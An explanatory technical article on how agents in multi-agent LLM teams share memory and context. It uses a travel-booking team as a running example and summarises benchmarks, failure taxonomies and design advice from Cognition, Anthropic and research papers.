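| Contradiction persistence | Both dates remain current | MemClaw marked the older record as outdated in 98 of 200 tests |
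| Provenance collapse | Nobody can tell where 19 May came from | All 50 chains of four records led back to the right writers |

Margalit and colleagues built both MemClaw and the software that tested it, used a single customer account, and did not compare it with any other service. Their favourable results therefore deserve some caution, though the unfavourable ones are more convincing. They also published the logs behind their figures.

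The leakage test also exposed a fault in the code that fetches a record by its ID. The service identified the agent making the request but ignored its identity, so an agent could read another fleet's records. The operators fixed this the next day, and in a new test all 36 forbidden requests failed. The new test didn't cover searches, but a separate experiment found no leaks in 80 searches by agents from other fleets. That result is hard to reconcile with the 72 leaks in the table.

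In a closer test of eight new facts, a teammate's first search found every one, typically in under a second. The service does its slow work before it confirms a write, so confirmation took 1.8 seconds in a typical case and more than 19 seconds in the slowest 1%. The three searches that failed did so because similar records ranked higher. For a fact as important as the dates, Hotels should therefore fetch a known record by its ID instead of searching for it.

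The contradiction test matters most for the travel team. Margalit and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of conflicting facts to MemClaw, such as two different regions for the same computer service. MemClaw accepted both facts in 90 of the pairs, and each time it marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. But it rejected 206 of the 400 writes as duplicates before the contradiction check could run. Some were real duplicates, because the test software produced repetitive text. Others only looked like duplicates, because a correction often differs from the original by one word.

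If MemClaw rejected "The trip starts on 19 May" as a copy of "The trip starts on 12 May", only the old date would remain, and the store would look consistent. Margalit and colleagues report that no test left two current records for the same fact, but that measure can't detect a store whose only record of a fact is wrong. The writer does get an error message, so the program should treat a rejected date change as a failure and stop bookings until someone resolves it.

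Margalit and colleagues propose checking for contradictions first whenever a record names its subject and property. The developer would also have to tell the service that a trip has only one set of dates, because MemClaw skips this check for properties that can have several values. The researchers' first attempt at the test failed partly for that reason.

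## What goes wrong when agents know different things?

Suppose every date in the travel team's trip file is current and no two records conflict. Flights finds a €240 flight that lands in Lisbon at 23:40. Hotels finds a cheap guesthouse whose reception closes at midnight. Both agents report their prices, and Budget confirms that the total is under €1,500. Every message is true, but the user reaches the guesthouse after reception has closed and can't get in.

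One agent knew that the flight landed at 23:40, and another knew that the hotel reception closed at midnight. Each had little reason to mention its fact, which was not a problem on its own. No agent saw both facts, so none noticed that the guest might arrive too late to check in.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have studied this problem in groups of people since the 1980s, starting with Garold Stasser and William Titus. In a hidden-profile task, all members of a group receive some of the same facts, and each also receives facts that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong option, so the group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know individually. Nobody knows at the start which facts are shared.

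People do badly when members of a group know different things. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on controlling communication in agent teams, cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which such groups talked much more about information everyone had than about information only one member had. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave tasks of this kind to both people and agents. In one of them, a group of four must choose where to evacuate:

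| Who knows it | Facts |
|---|---|
| Everyone | West City has a bridge and well-supplied hotels. East Town has a tunnel, shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a driveway and a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks its walking trails. |
| Member 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
| Member 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water. |
| Member 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel. |
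| Member 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck. |

North Hill looks like the worst option but is the right choice, because the bridge is about to flood and the burning truck blocks the tunnel. No member can work out either danger alone, and Member 1 might even find the river level reassuring.

On three such tasks, GPT-4.1 agents did better than people when they had all the facts, and worse when they had to get them from each other:

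| Accuracy | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Split facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Split facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| Every member has every fact | 60.4% | 73.3% |

### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks, nearly all for four agents. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them. The researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, got it right at least 80% of the time when given every fact and at most 20% of the time when the facts were split among them.

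Across 15 models of roughly the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 generation, teams averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents given all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's teams did best, at 67.1%, but still scored 31 points lower than a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with all the facts. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in teams.

The size of this gap shouldn't be taken as a failure rate for ordinary teams. The tasks passed a filter that selects for misleading shared facts, and a travel team's facts don't usually conspire against it like this. HiddenBench is more useful for finding out which step fails. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated:

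| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds in which each agent shares one or two facts and an objection to the favourite, then a summary and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| The program adds everything an agent knows to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them, so they failed because they didn't share them. Choosing recipients better wouldn't have helped, because the agents were already in one discussion. Weaker teams would agree on East Town before anyone had mentioned the truck.

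Asking agents to share information is less reliable than having the program share it. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy only to 46.7%, and telling them that they might know different things raised it to 36.7%.

### Do agents fail to send facts or to combine them?

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Silo-Bench*. They split data among 2 to 100 agents and gave them 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list. In the easiest tasks, one agent must collect a result from each of the others. In the middle group, agents mostly need data from their neighbours, and in the hardest, any agent may need data from any other. A run succeeds only if every agent submits the correct answer, which is stricter than most real teams require.

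DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 36.9% of runs, GPT-OSS-120B in 16.9% and Qwen3-Next in 8.2%. For GPT-OSS-120B, Liu and colleagues also report how one agent did with all the data:

| Agents in the team | Easiest: one agent / team | Middle: one agent / team | Hardest: one agent / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% / 82.0% | 90.0% / 62.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% / 51.3% | 73.3% / 22.0% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
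| 50 | 33.3% / 18.0% | 30.0% / 6.0% | 26.7% / 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% / 10.0% | 13.3% / 5.0% | 10.0% / 0% |

The total amount of data grows with the team, so the single agent gets worse too. Part of the decline in large teams is therefore due to harder problems. But the team did worse than the single agent at every size.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are good at exchanging information and bad at combining it. Their logs only partly support this. The most common fault, in 37.2% of the runs they classified, was that an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough teammates. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100. In 29.9% of runs the agents submitted different answers, which could also result from missing data. Agents had all the data and calculated wrongly in 28.6%. (A run can have more than one fault.)

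The two benchmarks are easier to reconcile when we compare the work each requires. The evacuation task has 11 short facts, which a capable model can combine in a sentence or two. Sorting data from 50 agents takes many steps, any of which can go wrong. The travel team's work is more like the evacuation task, so its developer should probably worry first about facts that no agent sends.

### When an honest summary leaves out the answer

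Agents can save tokens by exchanging conclusions instead of facts. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) describes exchanging only proposed actions as a natural alternative when agents can't share everything. But even an accurate conclusion can be useless to the agent that receives it.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, and the type that arrived is independent of the type ordered. Before they talk, each agent correctly puts the probability of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. They therefore learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, however many times they do it. If they exchange the types instead, they immediately know whether the connectors match.

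The cost of reporting only probabilities can be calculated exactly. Let $U$ be all the agents' private evidence and $P^*$ their honest probability reports. Let $R^*$ be the lowest expected log loss that a reader can achieve, where log loss is $-\log p$ and $p$ is the probability the reader gave to what actually happened. The information lost to the format is then

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U).$$

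In the connector example, a reader of the reports can't be right more than 50% of the time, so its loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A reader who knows both types is certain of the answer, so its loss is 0. The report format therefore removes all the information the two types give about the answer, even though both agents reported perfectly.

Sharing probabilities works well when each agent has an independent reading of the same thing. In a test with three sensors on one machine, combining the agents' probabilities with the right formula gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. On a task that required matching orders to products, the same method was correct in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the specifications was correct in all 60. The travel team also has a matching problem, so it needs the landing time and the closing time rather than reports that "this flight looks suitable"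 and "this hotel looks suitable".

### Newer models and real documents

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on problems drawn from contracts, tax cases, financial filings, medical papers and software. For nearly every problem they identified a minimal set of facts, meaning that the set is enough to reach the right decision and removing any one fact leaves it unsupported. They then compared three arrangements:

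1. One model receives all the necessary facts.
2. The program splits these facts among several agents, and a coordinator questions one agent at a time before deciding.
3. Each agent receives source documents that contain its fact, and has to find the fact itself.

Splitting the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average, and making agents find them lowered it by another 19.9. In one tax problem, an agent had to find George's payment of $5,012 in an excerpt instead of receiving it directly.

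A loss of 22.9 points is less than half the gap on HiddenBench, but this doesn't show that newer models share information better, because Park and colleagues did not select shared facts that point to a wrong answer. The result does weaken HiddenBench's most encouraging finding, that forced disclosure works. It works when an agent has a short list of facts, but an agent with a 200-page contract can disclose everything only by sending the whole contract, and it may not recognise the one clause that its teammates need.

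A stronger model also changed which kind of discussion worked best. When Qwen3 models both discussed the problem and made the final decision, speaking in turn helped by letting later speakers combine what earlier ones had said. When GPT-5.5 read the messages and made the decision instead, having all the agents reply at once worked best, presumably because GPT-5.5 did more of the combining itself. Old advice about how much agents should debate may therefore not hold when a strong model reads the messages and makes the final decision.

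### What failures look like in ordinary runs

In these experiments the researchers know which fact is missing because they hid it. In an ordinary failed run, somebody has to read the logs to find out what went wrong. Cemri and colleagues did this in 2025 for MAST, a taxonomy of failures in agent teams. Human experts developed 14 failure modes from about 150 runs and agreed on the labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the labels to more runs. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from such failures, reports a total of 1,642 logged runs across seven frameworks.

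MAST groups failure modes into problems with system design and instructions, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Misalignment accounts for roughly a third of the failures. The category also includes agents that drift off the task or act against their own reasoning, so not all of these failures came from missing information. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 3% of all failures. Failing to ask for clarification is more common than those two combined.

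Even these labels don't establish that an agent was at fault, because routing could produce the same log:

| MAST failure mode | How it might look in the travel team | A possible routing cause |
|---|---|---|
| Information withholding | Flights knows the landing time and doesn't tell Hotels | Flights can't send messages to Hotels |
| Ignored another agent's input | Hotels books the wrong night after Flights reports the new arrival day | The message never entered Hotels' context |
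| Failure to ask for clarification | Hotels guesses the arrival day | Hotels has no way to ask Flights |
| Loss of conversation history | The Planner forgets the €1,500 limit | An input filter removed the first message |

MAST counts how often each pattern appears but doesn't rerun the team with the missing fact supplied, so we can't tell how many failures a better choice of recipients would have prevented. The small share it reports for withholding may also be too low, because a log reader can easily miss a fact that no agent mentions. For example, a HiddenBench team that politely agrees on East Town looks as if it is working well.

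The choice of systems also limits the result. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agent teams behind MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for different people and keep private records. Its argument that lost history can't arise when each agent has its own context seems too strong, since a Claude Code session has its own context and can still lose an instruction when the program compacts the conversation.

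Other attempts to classify failures also rely heavily on judgement. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) separates failures of grounding, such as assuming something without checking it, from failures of querying and integration. Its expert raters agreed only modestly on whether grounding was present (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.4).

### Does more communication help?

More rounds of discussion helped up to a point. On three HiddenBench tasks, GPT-4.1 teams scored 10.8% after 5 rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. The drop after 15 rounds may be partly noise, but the extra rounds clearly didn't solve the problem. Larger teams didn't do better. Teams of three scored 51.4% and teams of seven 2.3%, although they worked on different tasks.

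Allowing longer messages helps when the length limit is very tight. In TeamGym's legal problems, raising GPT-5.5's limit from 32 to 128 tokens per message increased success from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 tokens brought no further improvement.

Asking agents better questions may matter more than getting longer answers from them. In TeamGym's financial problems, letting agents speak in turn beat having a coordinator question them by 17.8 points when each agent held one fact. The gap grew to 31.4 points when one agent held all the facts but one. Nearly every agent that was needed spoke, but the coordinator had asked for only part of what the agent knew. When Park and colleagues listed the topics each agent had evidence on and told the agent to report on all of them, most of that increase disappeared.

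The Planner can easily make the same mistake by asking Flights "How much is the cheapest flight?" It will get a correct price but no landing time. Asking for the price, both landing times and anything that could affect the hotel would take perhaps 30 more tokens.

When one agent has far more information than another needs, it works better for the second to ask a specific question. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of service decisions and another an error code to look up. If the table has 64 entries, an agent that doesn't know the code may have to send all of them, which takes 64 bits. If the recipient sends the code first, that takes 6 bits and the reply takes 1. With a limit of 64 tokens for messages, two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 cases when the agent with the code asked first, compared with 74 when the other agent sent as much of the table as it could. The advantage disappeared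 when a program compressed the table enough to fit within the limit. Asking first didn't help a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, because it often left the code out of its question.

Extra messages can also do serious harm. In TeamGym's tax problems, some agents had source documents to read but held none of the necessary facts, and they sent messages anyway. The team succeeded in 21.2% of runs. When Park and colleagues deleted those agents' messages, left the others unchanged and asked for a new decision, success rose to 68.9%. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra messages were distracting, contradictory or just long, but it is a strong argument against broadcasting every agent's thoughts about every document.

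### Facts that arrive and still don't count

An agent can also receive a fact and fail to use it. In the lookup task, Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, and it correctly answered 22 of 25 questions. With eight times as many tokens for reasoning, it correctly answered all 25. Nothing was wrong with the message, so resending it would not have addressed the cause of the errors.

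Models may also give a fact extra weight because many agents hold it. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) wrote decision tasks that tagged each fact with the agents that had it. In tasks arranged like a classic hidden profile, removing or shuffling the tags raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. The models tested included two from the DeepSeek V4 family, with their reasoning mode turned off.

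The travel team could make this mistake through ordinary broadcast. If the Planner tells everyone that the user prefers the city centre, a record of that one message, tagged with the names of the four agents that received it, looks like four pieces of evidence. A tag naming the original source would be less misleading.

Favouring facts that only one agent knows can correct for this when those facts are the useful ones, as they are in HiddenBench. On that benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.3% with only the private facts, about 20 points more than with all of them, and 5.6% with only the shared ones. To test other arrangements, Imel and colleagues varied which agents held the useful and misleading facts. Across these new tasks, keeping the rarest facts worked no better for Qwen than keeping facts at random (64.0% versus 64.5%).

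A full record of the discussion does not guarantee a good decision either. When agents discussed HiddenBench tasks freely, a reader with the complete transcript did worse than a reader with no notes. The agents had never mentioned most of the useful facts, and the transcript presumably repeated the misleading ones.

Training may eventually make agents better at this. Park and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on financial problems, rewarding it only for the team's final decision. On unseen problems with four agents, its average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, and all four agents spoke in 82.5% of runs, up from 62.5%. But the share of necessary facts in their messages did not measurably increase on those problems.

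## How much should each agent be told?

Sharing every fact helped the HiddenBench teams, but extra messages hurt TeamGym's tax teams. A developer therefore has to decide how much of the history to give each agent, from all of it to none.

Two AI companies published advice on how much to tell each agent within a day of each other in June 2025. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for sharing everything, while Anthropic described a research system whose agents work mostly independently.

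### The case for sharing everything

Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines a lead agent that has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The lead assigns the moving background to one subagent and the bird to another. The background agent misreads its assignment and makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other agent makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

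Yan draws two principles from this. The first is that agents should share full traces, not just individual messages. A trace is the complete record of an agent's run, including its tool calls and their results. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and conflicting decisions produce bad results. For instance, an agent that draws a bird also chooses a visual style, even if it never mentions one. By default, Yan would rule out any design that violates either principle.

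According to jxnl.co's write-up *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Cognition thinks that subagents should see everything the main agent saw and did, and that the final agent should see everything from all the agents before it.

The simplest design that follows both principles is a single agent that does all the work in order. Yan suggests that if the agent's history grows too long, another model can compress it into key details, events and decisions. Cognition had trained a small model for this, but Yan warns that the compression is hard to get right.

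Yan's essay contains no measurements. Its best evidence is probably the history of code editing. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model carry it out. The small model often misread descriptions that were slightly ambiguous, and by mid-2025 it was more common for one model to do both. This shows that information can get lost between deciding and acting, although the small models of 2024 were also much weaker than current ones.

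### Why a copy of the task isn't enough

Giving every subagent the user's original request would prevent some misunderstandings, but the lead usually has more information than the request contains. It may have discussed the task with the user over several turns or looked things up before dividing the work. A full trace would include these details.

Even a full trace covers only what happened before the agents split up. Suppose Flights and Hotels both receive the Planner's full trace, including the €1,500 limit, and start work at the same time. Flights chooses a direct flight for €800, and Hotels chooses a central room for €850. Each choice is under the limit, but together they cost €1,650. Neither agent overlooked anything in its context, but the trace didn't include a way to divide the money, so each agent made its own assumption.

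Sending more of the history can't fix this, because the agents made the conflicting choices after they received it. The Planner could instead allot €700 to flights and €800 to the hotel in advance. Or Flights could choose first and pass the price to Hotels, though this would take longer.

Deciding in advance works only for choices that somebody foresees. The Planner can easily foresee having to divide the money, but an agent that draws a game background makes dozens of choices about colour, scale and speed that nobody would think to list. That is the main reason to give such work to one agent. Subagents could also discuss their choices as they work, but Yan judged that in 2025 this wouldn't be much more reliable than using a single agent.

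### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans how to answer a question and starts several subagents to search in parallel. The subagents return their findings to the lead, which decides whether to search further. The lead also saves its plan outside its context, because the program cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens.

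The subagents depend heavily on their assignments. In early versions, the lead wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early agents also communicated too much, distracting each other with constant updates.

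On an internal Anthropic test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. The team probably did far more work, so this result doesn't show that separate contexts are better than shared ones. Anthropic reports that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Separate contexts help partly by letting a system use more tokens than would fit in one context.

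The two companies disagreed less than it seems. Anthropic wrote that teams were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and that most coding tasks offer less work that agents can do in parallel. Yan accepted that subagents could answer well-defined questions. If two agents search in different ways, the lead can still read both sets of findings and write one answer, but code that two agents write based on different assumptions may not run when combined.

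Anthropic also reduces the information lost when subagents report to the lead agent. A subagent can save its complete output to a file and send the lead only a short reference. The lead can open the file when it needs a detail, instead of relying on a summary or copying the whole output into its context.

### A reviewer that starts with nothing

By April 2026, Cognition was running its own teams of agents. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still advises against having several agents write in parallel, but recommends adding agents that review or advise a single writing agent.

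In one of these arrangements, Devin writes a change to a program and a second agent, Devin Review, checks it. The reviewer starts from the changed lines and can read the rest of the code, but it receives none of Devin's conversation, not even the user's instructions. It finds an average of two bugs per change, about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors and security vulnerabilities. Cognition found that the review worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand.

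Yan gives two reasons. After hours of work, the writer's context is full of abandoned approaches and command outputs, and models tend to make worse decisions when their contexts are long. The reviewer starts with a short context. It also has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question something the writer accepted because the user asked for it, such as an insecure way of storing passwords.

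These are Cognition's own figures, and it published no control. We can't tell how many bugs the same reviewer would have found with Devin's full history, or how many of the reported bugs were real. False alarms are a serious possibility, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently judged correct code to violate its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

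*Cross-Context Review* (2026) included a control, comparing a model's reviews of its own work in the session that produced it with reviews in a new session containing only the finished product. Reviews in the new session were better, even when the model got a second attempt in the original session. The second attempt brought no clear improvement over a single review (p = 0.11), so the advantage of a new session probably doesn't come just from reviewing twice. But the new-session reviews and the repeated reviews also differed in the language the model used, which may explain part of the gap.

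The benefit of a review also depends on who wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own draft helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had spent 86.2 seconds per task on its draft, compared with 38.5 for GPT-5.5, so it had probably already caught most of the problems a reviewer could find. Reviewers that rewrote code sometimes broke it, for instance by tidying up a delicate boundary case, which is a good reason to have the reviewer report problems and the writer fix them.

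A reviewer without history can't catch every mistake. If it saw only the travel team's finished itinerary, it could notice that the flight lands 20 minutes before the guesthouse's reception closes. But it couldn't tell that the trip was a week early, because the itinerary's dates, 12–16 May, are consistent with each other.

In Cognition's system, the reviewer reports bugs and Devin, which has the user's instructions, decides which ones to act on. This stops the reviewer from undoing something the user wanted, but it doesn't help if Devin misread the instructions. To catch that kind of mistake, the travel team could add a separate check that compares the itinerary with the user's exact words. The check needs the user's messages but none of the agents' discussion.

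A reviewer can receive guidance without seeing the conversation. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a review system at the company GA technologies that starts three types of reviewer, all without the orchestrator's conversation history. One reads only the source code, another can consult external sources, and the third selects relevant rules from files stored with the code. A rule such as "always check that the guest can get in on arrival" would help a travel reviewer without exposing it to the reasoning behind a particular booking.

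### An adviser that gets the whole history

Cognition also lets a fast, cheap coding model consult a stronger one when it gets stuck. Yan recommends sharing a copy of the cheap model's full context, because partial context can lead to bad advice and the cheap model can't be relied on to select the details that explain its problem. For the same reason, broad questions such as "what should I do?" work better than narrow ones. If the cheap model has never opened an important file, the stronger model should tell it to read that file and ask again.

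The adviser needs more history than the reviewer because it has to know which fixes the writer has already tried and how they failed, and that information is often only in the history. The reviewer can find most of what it needs in the code.

This arrangement didn't work well with Cognition's own SWE-1.5 model, which was bad at recognising when to ask for help and what to ask. Yan reports real gains in difficult cases when Claude and GPT models advised each other, but gives no figures. He also presents sharing the full context as a reasonable compromise, not as the option that did best in a controlled test.

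Sharing less information between agents can cause problems, as Cognition found with manager agents that divide large jobs among several copies of Devin. The managers gave overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well, and assumed that the other agents could see what they saw. Agents also didn't pass discoveries to their teammates unless Cognition specifically worked on getting them to.

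### Choosing what to send by relevance

A program can also select the relevant parts of the history for each agent. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-Router*, do this with a method called Role-Conditioned Context Routing (RCR), which they last revised in November 2026. The team stores short records in a shared memory, each labelled with the role that produced it, the stage of the task and the time. Before each model call, RCR goes through these steps:

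1. A small trained model gives each record a relevance score between 0 and 1, based on its text and age, the agent's role and the current stage.
2. Another small model sets the agent's token budget at 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096.
3. The program sorts the records by score per token and adds each one that still fits the budget.
4. It compares the total score of this set with that of the best single record, and sends whichever is higher. This prevents a few short records from crowding out a long one that matters more.

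The aim is to find the set of records $C$ that solves

$$\max_{C \subseteq M} \sum_{m \in C} \alpha(m; R, S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m \in C} \ell(m) \le B.$$

Here $M$ is the shared memory, $\alpha(m; R, S)$ is the relevance of record $m$ to role $R$ at stage $S$, $\ell(m)$ is its length in tokens, and $B$ is the budget. The steps above find an approximate solution quickly.

For a small example, suppose that Hotels has a budget of 100 tokens and the shared memory contains four records:

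| Record | Tokens | Score for Hotels | Score per token | Sent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and dates | 20 | 0.9 | 0.045 | Yes |
| User's hotel preferences | 60 | 0.8 | 0.013 | Yes |
| Landing time | 25 | 0.3 | 0.012 | No |
| Rejected flights | 90 | 0.1 | 0.001 | No |

The program sensibly leaves out the rejected flights, but it also leaves out the landing time, which would exceed the budget by five tokens. The formula rates this selection as the best because it measures value only by the scores. If the scorer gives the landing time too low a score, the Hotels agent may book the guesthouse that closes at midnight.

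The way Liu and colleagues train the scorer could cause this error. A record counts as relevant if the agents used it in a successful run. An unused record counts as mild evidence of irrelevance if it has the wrong role or stage label, or doesn't resemble the useful records. The landing time has Flights' label, so if Hotels didn't use it in the training runs, the scorer would learn to withhold it from Hotels.

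#### What RCR gains

Liu and colleagues compared RCR with full sharing and with fixed templates that always give a role the same kinds of information. They used GPT-5-mini on three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ALFWorld has simulated household tasks, and WebShop has agents look for products that meet a buyer's requirements:

| Benchmark | Full sharing: tokens / score | Fixed templates: tokens / score | RCR: tokens / score |
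|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, out of 100 | 5,100 / 74.6 | 3,850 / 76.1 | 3,630 / 83.6 |
| ALFWorld, % successful | 6,820 / 59.1 | 5,120 / 62.2 | 4,300 / 67.3 |
| WebShop, out of 1 | 9,780 / 0.565 | 7,120 / 0.616 | 5,910 / 0.653 |

RCR used 29% to 40% fewer tokens than full sharing and scored higher on every benchmark. It also did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, without retraining the scorer for either. But most of the improvement seems to come from selecting records, even when the selection ignores the agent's role. A generic learned ranking method scored 82.5 on HotPotQA and 67.0% on ALFWorld, with almost as few tokens as RCR.

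The learned budgets mainly save tokens. When Liu and colleagues chose one fixed budget for each role by testing, the HotPotQA score was 83.8 and the agents used 4,210 tokens. A developer who doesn't want to train a budget model could use fixed budgets chosen this way without losing accuracy.

It is less clear whether extra context hurt the agents. In one test, raising a fixed context budget from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens lowered the HotPotQA score from 83.6 to 82.0, so the extra context may have distracted them. But another test, apparently with the same 2,048-token budget, gave a score of 81.2. If that is the right baseline, the larger budget helped slightly.

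The memories in these tests were also small, averaging 3,200 to 5,600 tokens. Any current model can read that much, so we can't tell from these results how well RCR would select from a history of 200,000 tokens. RCR does save more tokens as the team grows. When Liu and colleagues went from three agents to six on HotPotQA, full sharing used twice as many tokens and scored about the same, while RCR used 65% more tokens and its score rose to 85.7.

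In one of the paper's worked examples, the scorer rated an outdated record about Cambridge as highly relevant. That record took up part of the budget, so the searching agent didn't receive the evidence needed to answer the question.

### Learning which arrows to keep

RCR selects individual records. Other methods choose which agents communicate at all. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Cut the Crap*, removed 10% to 30% of the connections between four GPT-3.5 agents at random, and scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU rose by up to 2.83%. Their method, AgentPrune, learns which connections to remove. In simplified form, it solves

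$$\max_W \; \mathbb{E}_{G \sim W}[\phi(G)] - \operatorname{rank}(W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A - W \rVert_F \le \delta.$$

$A$ is a table with a 1 for each existing arrow and a 0 elsewhere, and $W$ gives each arrow a learned weight. The program uses these weights to sample a graph $G$, and $\phi(G)$ is the team's score with that graph. The rank of $W$ is low when the agents' connections follow a few common patterns, and the condition keeps $W$ close to $A$. Because rank is hard to minimise directly, AgentPrune minimises the sum of $W$'s singular values instead.

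For benchmarks with many questions, the program trains on 5 or 10 of them, raising the weights of arrows in graphs that score well. It then deletes the arrows with the lowest weights and uses the remaining graph for all the other questions. Zhang and colleagues added this to teams of five GPT-4 agents in two existing frameworks:

| Framework and benchmark | Score before → after | Cost before → after |
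|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, MMLU | 82.13 → 82.78 | $7.54 → $6.09 |
| AutoGen, HumanEval | 85.41 → 86.65 | $8.83 → $7.34 |
| GPTSwarm, MMLU | 83.98 → 83.05 | $47.60 → $23.05 |
| GPTSwarm, HumanEval | 84.49 → 84.96 | $57.49 → $29.80 |

Scores hardly changed, and GPTSwarm's costs fell by about half. AutoGen's costs fell by less than its input tokens did. On HumanEval, its agents read 36% fewer tokens but wrote 7% more, and the cost fell by only 17%.

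This effect can outweigh the savings. In *Codebook Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that teams with fewer connections tended to use more tokens (a correlation of about −0.4), because their agents wrote longer answers. On a set of mathematics problems, a chain used 2.9 times as many tokens as a fully connected team. The earlier calculation for the travel team's listener lists assumed that every message was 500 tokens long, however much its sender had read. A developer should therefore measure the tokens a team uses instead of counting its connections.

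Yu and colleagues built a system that picks a communication graph for each question by predicting the graph's score and token use. It averaged 84.6% on six benchmarks, against 83.0% for the best competing method. But the best of three simple graphs (a chain, a star or full connection) came within 1.4 points of every generated graph they measured. They also report that successful graphs fall into about six designs, which is unsurprising because they collected their training data with only six.

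*Learning Who Talks to Whom* redraws the graph in every round and trains its routing program with a reward equal to the task score minus a penalty for tokens used. With GPT-OSS-120B, the method averaged 75.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 71.8% for an earlier learned method, *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), and used 15% fewer tokens. On three of the nine benchmarks, competitions with 30 problems each, the improvement was a single problem. *Agent Q-Mix* already used few tokens because its agents communicate little on easy questions. On MMLU-Pro, it used 112,000, compared with 97,000 for a single agent and at least 471,000 for the other teams.

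Removing whole agents saves more tokens but puts accuracy at greater risk. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that removing 25% of connections and 20% of agents cut token use by 25% and slightly raised average accuracy. Removing 40% of agents cut token use by 43%, but the HumanEval score fell by 6.5 percentage points.

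These results probably don't carry over to the travel team. In benchmarks like these, every agent normally receives the whole question, so removing an arrow can't withhold a fact that only one agent has. A learned graph could also lose an arrow that is rarely needed. If a late landing affects one trip in 20, there is about a 60% chance that a training sample of 10 trips will include no late landings, which would make the arrow from Flights to Hotels look redundant.

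### Full history, summary or clean start

Token cost is often less important than it appears. Let $q_h$ be the probability of a costly mistake if the agent has the full history, and $q_s$ the probability if it has a summary. Let $L$ be the cost of the mistake and $c$ the extra cost of reading the history. The full history is worth sending if

$$(q_s - q_h)L > c.$$

Suppose a mistake wastes an €80 hotel night, and including the full history adds €0.05 to each model call. If Hotels makes one call per trip, the history breaks even if it prevents one mistake every 1,600 trips. If Hotels rereads it over 40 calls, the extra cost is €2 per trip, and the history has to prevent one mistake every 40 trips. But if the history distracts Hotels enough to make mistakes more likely, it isn't worth sending even if it adds no cost per call.

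A full history therefore suits an agent that continues or advises on work already under way, especially when nobody can predict which earlier details will matter. The history has to fit in the context, and the model must still be able to find what it needs there.

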